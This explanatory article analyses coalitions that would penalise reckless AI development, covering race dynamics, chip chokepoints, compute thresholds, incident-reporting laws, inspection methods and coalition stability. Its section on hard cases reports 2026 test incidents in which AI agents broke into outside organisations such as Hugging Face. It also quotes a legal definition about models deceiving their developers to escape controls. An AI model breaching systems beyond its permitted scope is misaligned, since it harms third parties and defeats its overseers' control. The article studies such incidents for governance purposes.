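# Coalitions of countries and companies to penalise reckless or monopolistic AI development

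## Why restraint by some AI developers fails without others

A coalition on AI is a group of states, companies or both that accepts common rules for developing AI and treats its members differently from outsiders. Members might share computing power, refuse to sell chips to a state that stays out, or both. Advocates propose coalitions to counter reckless development, in which a developer builds powerful systems without adequate precautions, and monopolistic development, in which a firm or state tries to gain lasting control of a market or sole possession of AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals. Both concerns centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on compute, the computing power needed to train and run them. Some proposals look further ahead, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,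 2026) defines ASI as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, but notes that no definition is generally accepted.

A developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone shares any resulting safety benefit, including rivals that never slowed. Economists call such rivals free riders. They may also cancel out the benefit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposes an international halt to superintelligence, expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on as before.

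### Safety as a collective-action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early full account of how this difficulty affects companies. Testing a system, studying its side effects and delaying its release all take time and money. Where being first is an advantage, they can also make a company fall behind its rivals. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, which gives the rivals a reason to cut too. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, credit Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with the idea of this "race to the bottom". They classify it as a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

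Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally cut safety to get there first. Askell and her co-authors attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Their argument depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they concede that in many industries later entrants do better.

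### The payoff table

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use numbers to rank the possible outcomes of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The table below shows how supporters of racing rank these outcomes. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
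|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer that they both hold back and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to hold back does not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

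Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the table misdescribes AI. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both developers race, because a race raises the chance of war and of losing control of the technology. They also lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for racing alone, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal the winning model or sabotage the project. A developer that expects its rival to hold back now gets 3 whether it races or not. Racing still never gives a lower payoff than holding back, and it gives a higher one if the rival races. But any further gain from cooperation would create a different game, in which a developer does better by holding back if its rival does too. The paper claims several such gains.

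In an assurance problem, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence has this form. An assurance problem has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. Either both sides race or both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

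How sure of the other must a developer be? Askell and colleagues give the condition. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will hold back. A should hold back when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is A's payoff if both hold back, *b* if A alone holds back, *c* if A alone races and *d* if both race. With the numbers in the table, *p* would have to exceed 2, which no probability can. Now suppose that somebody imposes a penalty worth 2 on a developer that races while the other holds back. The value of *c* falls from 4 to 2, and A should hold back as soon as *p* exceeds two thirds. The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and what remains is to make each side confident enough of the other.

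The same inequality gives the five conditions that Askell and her co-authors say favour cooperation: more trust, more to gain from mutual restraint, less to lose from being the only one to hold back, less to gain from being the only one to race, and a worse outcome if everyone races. Repetition also helps, because a developer that expects to meet its rival again has reason to fear retaliation. But Askell and her co-authors warn that very fast progress in AI could make the contest more like a single round.

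### Which game developers are in

Whether AI developers would prefer joint restraint to racing depends on how dangerous they think the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows this with a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping a disaster that wipes out their score. Both therefore do better under joint restraint only if the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Below that level, there is no dilemma for a coalition to solve.

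Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar division in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of it, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Two level firms earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing for ever if

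λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective rate at which disaster strikes if both firms race, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed. α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied, and when it is high, pacing is the only one. In between, both are possible, so two firms can be stuck in a race that leaves each of them poorer than restraint would. Outside pressure matters most in this middle range. The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, and a firm that also cared about the public would slow down sooner. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

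Roussel and colleagues find that more trust between states would not always prevent a race. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states think the catastrophe terrible enough, both pause. If they fear it less than they fear losing, and are nearly level, both race. In some cases between these, they face an assurance problem, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake. Reassurance would not stop the laggard, which already expects the leader to pause and is taking advantage of that. Only a change in what the laggard stands to gain or lose would stop it. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and where each outcome occurs in the model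 depends on how states perceive the danger, which nobody has measured well. Still, a real coalition would have to expect rivals to disagree about the danger, and therefore about which of these games they are playing.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The letter contained no procedure for checking who had stopped and no consequence for a laboratory that carried on.

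Its organisers saw the problem much as Katzke and Futerman later did. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the laboratories would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. It suggested using the amount of compute in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. No such commitment followed, though the letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. One signatory, Elon Musk, said that June that he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause, Fortune (2023) reported. Six months after the letter, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", although the debate had deepened public unease about it. The Future of Life Institute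 conceded that the pause "never materialized" and that rivalry between companies had, if anything, intensified.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes the failure to the fact that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. This explanation is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's 2026 statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But laboratories that thought the danger small, or that hoped to win, would have behaved the same way in 2023, so their behaviour then cannot confirm the explanation.

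### Four forms of cooperation

Writers on AI policy often run together four arrangements that act on different parts of the payoff table.

A **voluntary pledge** is a public promise with no agreed penalty behind it. It can raise *p*, each developer's confidence in the others, and a developer that breaks it loses some reputation. A **treaty** binds the states that ratify it under international law. It may provide for inspections and for penalties against members that cheat, but it does not bind a state that never signs. A **club** reserves some benefit for its members, such as shared compute, which makes mutual restraint worth more to them. A **coalition that penalises outsiders** also lowers the payoff of racing for developers that never accepted its rules.

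Whether a coalition is acting as a club or imposing a penalty depends on what the outsider had before. An outsider is no worse off if members build a shared computing centre and exclude it, but it is worse off if they stop selling it chips that it used to buy.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a treaty that combines incentives with penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips. Members could sabotage forbidden projects as a later step. The team wants to reach outsiders because they could undermine the members' own restraint. Firms outside the treaty, free of safety costs, could undercut firms inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. Researchers could emigrate and take scarce expertise with them. A member could also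 secretly move forbidden work to a country where nobody inspects it.

### The chip supply chain

Most proposed penalties rely on control over chips. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised processors, and a few firms in a few countries control the main stages of making them. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can deny others access. The table follows the MIRI Technical Governance Team's account.

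| Stage | What it contributes | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The layout of the processor | US companies for the vast majority of chips, mostly Nvidia |
| Fabrication | The finished processor | TSMC of Taiwan for almost all of them, in only a couple of plants |
| Lithography | Machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
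| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory that feeds data to the processor | Mainly SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States |

The stages of the chip supply chain depend on one another. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make the processors it designs, and TSMC needs ASML's machines to make them. The United States is strong in design and has a share of memory production, but to deny chips effectively it needs the Netherlands to withhold new lithography machines and Taiwan to refuse manufacturing orders. Denying chips therefore itself requires cooperation, and each participant gives up sales by taking part.

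The team describes the suppliers' shares in words, without percentages. It is also arguing for a cause, so its judgement that China is making only slow progress in copying each stage deserves more caution than its list of firms.

Controls on new chips do not cover the chips that outsiders already own, and an outsider may rent computing time in a member country unless somebody checks what customers run there. The team expects the outsiders' stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. Better algorithms would counteract this decline by reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, but the team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing about threats to sabotage data centres, also expect that progress in algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to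 advance beyond today's frontier without large centres.

Much also depends on whether China joins the coalition. If China, the United States and their close allies were all members, the team considers it virtually impossible for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Leaving China out would give it a stronger reason to finish its own supply chain.

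## What counts as a breach, and how it would be detected

Advocates of coalitions usually target developers that are "uncooperative" or "reckless", and the two words describe different faults. An uncooperative actor rejects the coalition's rules, or accepts them and then breaks them. A reckless actor knows that its work exposes other people to a serious risk and carries on without precautions that would justify it, which is close to the meaning of recklessness in criminal law. A state that stays out of a coalition to protect its sovereignty might still test its models with great care, and a member that keeps every rule might still be reckless if the rules overlooked the danger.

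Recklessness is hard to prove, because it depends on what the developer knew. A developer that ran no tests can claim it knew of no danger. Coalition rules therefore have to define a breach by acts or facts that others can observe.

### From refusal to accident

Refusing to join breaks no obligation, so members that penalise an outsider need a different reason, namely that its freedom endangers them.

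Breaking a promise is a breach only if the promise was binding. Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made them legal duties. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework and faces a fine if it does not follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can make a breach less likely by promising less.

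Exceeding a limit is simpler to judge, because members can dispute only the measurement. Hiding information can be a breach even when the hidden work is harmless, since members that cannot see what a rival is doing will assume it is dangerous.

A coalition does better to penalise members for skipping precautions or failing to report accidents than for the accidents themselves. An accident can result from bad luck despite every reasonable precaution. If the coalition penalises accidents as such, members will conceal them and nobody else will learn from them.

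### What should trigger a penalty

Most proposals start from training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban training above one threshold and regulate it above a lower one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, proposes a similar pair of thresholds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the European thresholds, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Illinois closely followed those of California and New York. The highest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the lowest.

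| Training operations | What follows above this level | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation and proof of safeguards | Miotti's draft treaty |
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring of the run | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement |
| 10²³ | An indication that the model is general-purpose | European Commission guidelines |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Both draft agreements |
| 10²⁵ | A rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | EU AI Act |
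| 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties | US state laws |

Compute is a practical trigger because a developer knows before it starts a run whether the rule will apply, and inspectors can count chips. It is less useful as a measure of danger. A compute limit treats a closely supervised run with familiar methods the same way as a risky experiment of equal size, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities. A limit also misses dangerous models that need less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the European threshold and one twenty-fifth of the American one. Gomes notes that its performance was said to rival that of leading proprietary systems.

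These gaps widen over time because better algorithms and data make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute. Miotti called his thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expected states to lower them at yearly conferences. Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same figure of 10²⁴ for their ban, although by then a training run of that size could produce a more capable model. They call their choice conservative, since nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

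A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when tested. This is closer to the danger itself than a compute limit is, and it can catch a small model that such a limit would miss. But the result arrives only after the model exists, when its developer may already be using it internally or a thief may have copied it. The tests are also immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if inspectors are certain they have the right model. A poor test can miss a real ability, especially if the developer gains from a low score. It can also flag as dangerous a model whose performance in the laboratory would never lead to harm, or whose safeguards are good enough to contain it.

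A conduct trigger penalises choices that the developer controls, such as releasing a model without testing it or making false statements about its safety. It will sometimes catch a harmless firm that files a document late, and it will miss a firm that completes every required step but still causes a disaster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has met this problem in its own rules. He thinks that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the compliance effort would very likely go to items of little importance, while some of the largest risks would be missing from the list. A treaty among rival states would take much longer to amend than a company's own list.

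Recent proposals combine the triggers because each has different weaknesses. In Amodei's plan, a compute threshold decides which models must undergo outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government may block a release if the tests reveal an unacceptable risk. California uses compute and company revenue to decide which developers have duties, then fines them for particular conduct. Under this kind of arrangement, a harmless developer caught by the compute threshold has to pay for testing but can continue its work, although models below the threshold still escape testing.

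### Four hard cases

An **open-weight release** lets anyone download a model's trained parameters, run them and alter them, and no later penalty can recall the copies. A compute trigger may cover the original developer, but it does little to constrain people who modify the model afterwards. Gomes cites an experiment in which as few as ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. European guidelines impose a provider's duties on a modifier only after a significant modification, and this one is tiny. Somebody who used a trivial amount of compute to alter a downloaded model would also appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier developer.

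Rules can therefore do little good after a model's weights are released, and the obvious breach is to publish them without testing how the model behaves once somebody has removed its safeguards. Gomes opposes relying on restriction alone. He points out that the same experiment worked on a closed model whose maker sold fine-tuning as a service, and he expects bans to push users towards unsupervised systems. The closed model still differs in that its maker can withdraw the fine-tuning service, which is impossible with weights that people have already downloaded.

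**A state that tolerates a reckless firm** may still obey every limit in a treaty, and the firm cannot breach the treaty because treaties bind only states. Miotti's draft makes each state responsible for regulating dangerous developers under its jurisdiction, so the state's failure to act is the breach. Members would then have to distinguish a government that knew and did nothing from one that was deceived. They could notify the government formally and treat its failure to act within a fixed period as the breach. A state that never joined commits no breach, so members could penalise it only through a penalty that applies to non-members.

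**A member that trains abroad** can avoid any rule tied to territory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could train elsewhere and have no obligations under the Act until it offered the model in New York. California defines a frontier developer by how much compute a person has used, regardless of where. A coalition would need a rule like California's that applies to whoever controls the training run, and access to the records of foreign data centres.

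**The test incidents of 2026** fit none of the triggers well. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to an August 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August, and coverage in Fortune. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month.

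A compute threshold would have identified the large developers but not shown how they ran their tests. A ban on releasing untested models would not have applied, because the agents were being tested. A capability trigger depends on tests of this kind, so a coalition that requires them also creates opportunities for such accidents. Neither company had refused to cooperate with anyone or set out to attack a third party. Whether either was reckless depends on what it knew about weaknesses in how it isolated the agents.

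Nor would the incidents clearly have met California's definition of a "critical safety incident". This covers the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

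A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars could qualify as a reportable incident only if it counted as deception, and lawyers could dispute what the test was designed to elicit. To learn of such break-ins, a coalition would have to make developers report every case in which an agent entered an outside system without permission, however small the damage. It could reserve penalties for developers that failed to isolate their tests properly.

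### What developers must already disclose

The American state laws share a template. They apply to frontier developers, meaning those that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and require the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents.

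Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (McDermott, 2026) gives the state's deadlines for reporting incidents.

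The EU AI Act instead requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them along with possible corrections.

| Law | Deadline for an incident report | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
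| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

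In all three American states, the deadline shrinks to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

In California and New York, a large developer risks the same fine for failing to report an incident as for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. New York also requires a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners, and it can charge $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or false. In the EU, the Commission can fine companies for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information, and it can also restrict a model's sale.

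In California and New York, smaller companies that train a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under those clauses.

The disclosures also would not reach a coalition automatically. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California may pass a report to the federal government, and New York may pass one to other government bodies. A rival state deciding whether to keep its own promise would see the published frameworks and risk summaries, but not the incident reports, which would matter most to it.

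### Whether reporting duties discourage testing

California's reporting deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident, and the duty to send summaries of internal risks covers only the assessments the developer has made. A company that looks less for faults therefore has less to report. Suppose a company would lose 5 through delay and bad publicity if it found a fault. If it doesn't look, it has a one in four chance of being exposed and losing 10. Its average loss from not looking is then 2.5, so a company that cared only about its own losses would choose not to look.

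The laws contain some protection against this. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, so dropping a promised test is a breach. Summaries published at release must include the results of risk assessments, so customers and rivals can notice when the assessments are thin. New York's deadline also starts once a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying that conclusion. These rules do little about a company that promised few tests from the start.

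Information can also come from people with less to lose. California and New York accept incident reports from members of the public, and in July 2026 the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it. Illinois' auditors will be independent, and LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), notes that the law sets rules for their access and for publishing their findings. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, would also require outside testing above a compute threshold. A developer could then no longer avoid bad results by not testing, although it might still make the tester's work difficult.

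Keeping reports confidential makes it less risky for a developer to report honestly, but it also leaves other developers and the public uninformed. It is too early to know how these effects balance in practice, because the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### What inspectors can confirm

Rivals' self-reports need to be verified, and the best-developed proposals begin by locating chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A newer method would have each chip prove its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Scher and Thiergart caution that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Tracking would also miss any chips left out of the original inventory, such as smuggled ones, and it wouldn't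 show what the chips are being used for.

Inspectors need access to a data centre to check whether its chips have been used for a forbidden training run. The operator could keep a register of every job its chips ran, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip-hours that were unaccounted for and check that the total was too small to hide a forbidden run. The repeat runs would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

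Another method limits the connections between groups of chips. Text going in and out of a finished model uses little bandwidth, whereas training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but only very slowly with the outside. The group could then run existing models but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though someone would have to guard the equipment.

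Inspection works badly against undeclared sites. A violator could spread a training run across many fairly small data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think even those may need monitoring. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses.

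Intelligence agencies can look for the hidden sites, and might find them by following shipments or noticing unusual electricity consumption. A member could then test those findings by demanding an inspection of the suspected site, known as a challenge inspection. Power use can suggest that a building contains many chips, but a well-resourced state could disguise what the chips were doing. Intelligence also has a political weakness, because a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned something, and other members may be unwilling to impose a costly penalty on its word alone.

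Whistleblowers and interviews can expose what counting chips would not, such as a secret research programme, an order to falsify a register or a decision to ignore a failed test. Scher and Thiergart expect these sources to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Such sources are especially important for Scher and colleagues' plan, which would ban some research on algorithms as well as large training runs, because research on algorithms can advance with very little hardware. But an informant may know only part of what happened, and people who work on a secret state project run much greater risks by speaking out than employees in California do.

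SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that many AI agreements could probably be verified, even at short notice, if governments allowed physical access. Most of the technical methods that could replace this access needed years of development. Their conclusion depends on strong political support, including some cooperation from the inspected states, and a state planning to cheat would be the least likely to cooperate.

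### How much detection is enough

A penalty deters a developer that weighs only gains and losses when

*q*·*F* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from a breach, *F* is the penalty and *q* is the probability that the developer will have to pay it. Take a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30. If members detect 25 per cent of breaches and always impose the penalty, the expected penalty is 7.5 and cheating pays. At 40 per cent it is 12 and cheating no longer pays. The dividing line is one third.

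Combining methods can move a coalition across that line. If chip tracking has a 25 per cent chance of exposing a breach and whistleblowers have an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40 per cent. The gain is smaller if the methods tend to fail in the same cases, as they might at a remote site with a few loyal staff.

Detection deters breaches only if members act on it. If they detect 40 per cent of breaches but agree on a penalty in only four cases out of five, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 9.6, which is less than the gain from cheating. False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose the coalition penalises every breach it detects but also wrongly penalises 10 per cent of the members that obey. An honest member then expects to lose 3 and a cheat expects to lose 12. The difference of 9 is again less than the gain from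 cheating. A vague rule or an unreliable test can therefore cancel the benefit of better surveillance.

Taking away the gain lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence. If a developer that is caught must delete the model, it loses the gain of 10 as well as paying the penalty of 30, so any chance of detection above 25 per cent deters it.

By this standard the American fines are small. A company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the fines to apply, takes in $1 million in less than a day. If it had a 40 per cent chance of having to pay, a $1 million fine would deter only a breach worth less than $400,000, unless lawsuits or lost customers added to the cost. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a more serious threat to a large company.

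A fine might not deter a developer if the breach could give it sole possession of AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, because the gain could exceed any penalty and the developer might be able to refuse to pay. Coalition members would then need to discover the training run early enough to stop it, since an inspection that found it a year later would be of little use.

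## Why coalitions grow, stall or collapse

A coalition needs members before it can inspect or penalise anyone, but no higher authority can make a state join or keep its word. Economists have studied the decision to join mostly through pollution and climate treaties, where a country that does nothing still enjoys the cleaner air that others pay for. They have used models to explain why so many agreements stay small or require little of their members, and when penalties on outsiders can change that.

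### When a coalition is stable

The standard test of stability comes from research in the 1980s on price-fixing cartels, whose members are tempted to leave and undercut the rest. Let *M*(*k*) be a member's payoff when *k* states belong to the coalition, and *O*(*k*) an outsider's payoff. The coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

*M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

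*O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1)

A stable coalition meets both conditions.

In a simple example with ten identical states, a state that restrains its AI developers loses 3.5 units and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each state gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 if all ten do this and nothing if none does. If coalition members restrain their developers only when this leaves them better off than if they all gave up, the coalition needs at least four members, since four would each gain 0.5 and three would each lose 0.5.

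A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would give up, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member, so it has no reason to join. Every larger coalition loses members, because a state that leaves saves 3.5 and loses a benefit of only 1. In a coalition of all ten, a member would get 9 by leaving and 6.5 by staying. Membership therefore stalls at four, where even the outsiders get less than they would if all ten took part.

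This test considers only a single departure. A more far-sighted state would also consider who might follow it out. If one member left a coalition of eight, others would keep leaving until only four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 4 instead of the 4.5 it had as a member. Eight far-sighted states could therefore hold together, but ten could not, because the first to leave would expect the departures to stop at eight.

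*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. In one model, the coalition's size, its terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, countries interact indefinitely and can punish a defector, but only with punishments they would not later agree to call off. In both models, an agreement can achieve little more than no agreement when many countries share the resource.

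In a simple model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, however many countries there are. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". Members choose how much to cut their emissions, and each has to cut more in a larger coalition because more countries benefit from the cuts, so leaving becomes more attractive with each new member. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

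Barrett's pessimism depends on many countries having to cooperate. A few states hold most of the world's capacity to build frontier AI, so a coalition of the right four might cover nearly all of the danger. But this helps only while advanced AI remains too difficult or expensive for everyone else to build.

### Penalties and tipping points

A fixed penalty of 2.5 on every outsider would make full membership stable in the ten-state example. A state that left would get 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, the same as it gets by staying. With any larger penalty, it would be worse off leaving.

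In practice, the penalty grows with the coalition, because a state can get round two members' refusal to trade with it much more easily than nine members'. A fixed penalty would require somebody who could impose it in full from the start. The table shows the choice one state faces if each member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider.

| Other states already in | Stay out, no penalties | Stay out, 0.5 from each member | Join |
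|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

A state does better outside the coalition when four others are in, is indifferent when five are, and gains by joining only when more than five are. Beyond that point, each new member increases the penalty on those still outside, so the coalition grows until it includes everyone. Below it, the same penalties achieve nothing, and a coalition of five shrinks to four because each member has only four partners and does better by leaving.

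An early coalition can therefore look like a failure when it is close to success. A coalition of four would never grow if outsiders decided one at a time whether to join. But if two outsiders joined together, each would get 2.5 instead of 2, and the remaining four would then want to follow. Getting outsiders to join together can help as much here as harsher penalties.

The example so far assumes that members lose nothing by penalising outsiders. If each member instead lost 0.2 for every outsider it penalised, a state would join only once seven others had joined. Each member loses the most when the coalition is small, because there are more outsiders to penalise. If every state joins, the penalties remain only a threat and members lose nothing.

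*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) explains why tipping points arise. Trade sanctions on outsiders turn joining into a coordination game, in which each state wants to take part if enough others do. Members still face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like the others to show restraint while it secretly does not. A coalition might therefore attract every state and still fail because members cheat. Barrett argues that the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, were wrong to concentrate on targets and timetables and neglect how to secure participation and enforcement.

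### The logic of minimum participation

A state that restrains its developers alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 in the example, so no state wants to go first. A minimum-participation clause removes this risk because states that sign early are not bound until enough others have signed.

The right threshold depends on the tipping point. If members impose penalties of 0.5 each and the clause requires only four signatures, the agreement takes effect and then stalls. If it requires six, the sixth signature raises each signatory's payoff from 0 to 2.5, and the other four states then gain by joining. If it requires all ten, any state that refuses loses the whole 6.5, even without penalties, but every state also has a veto, including one that wants the agreement to fail or hopes to be paid for its signature.

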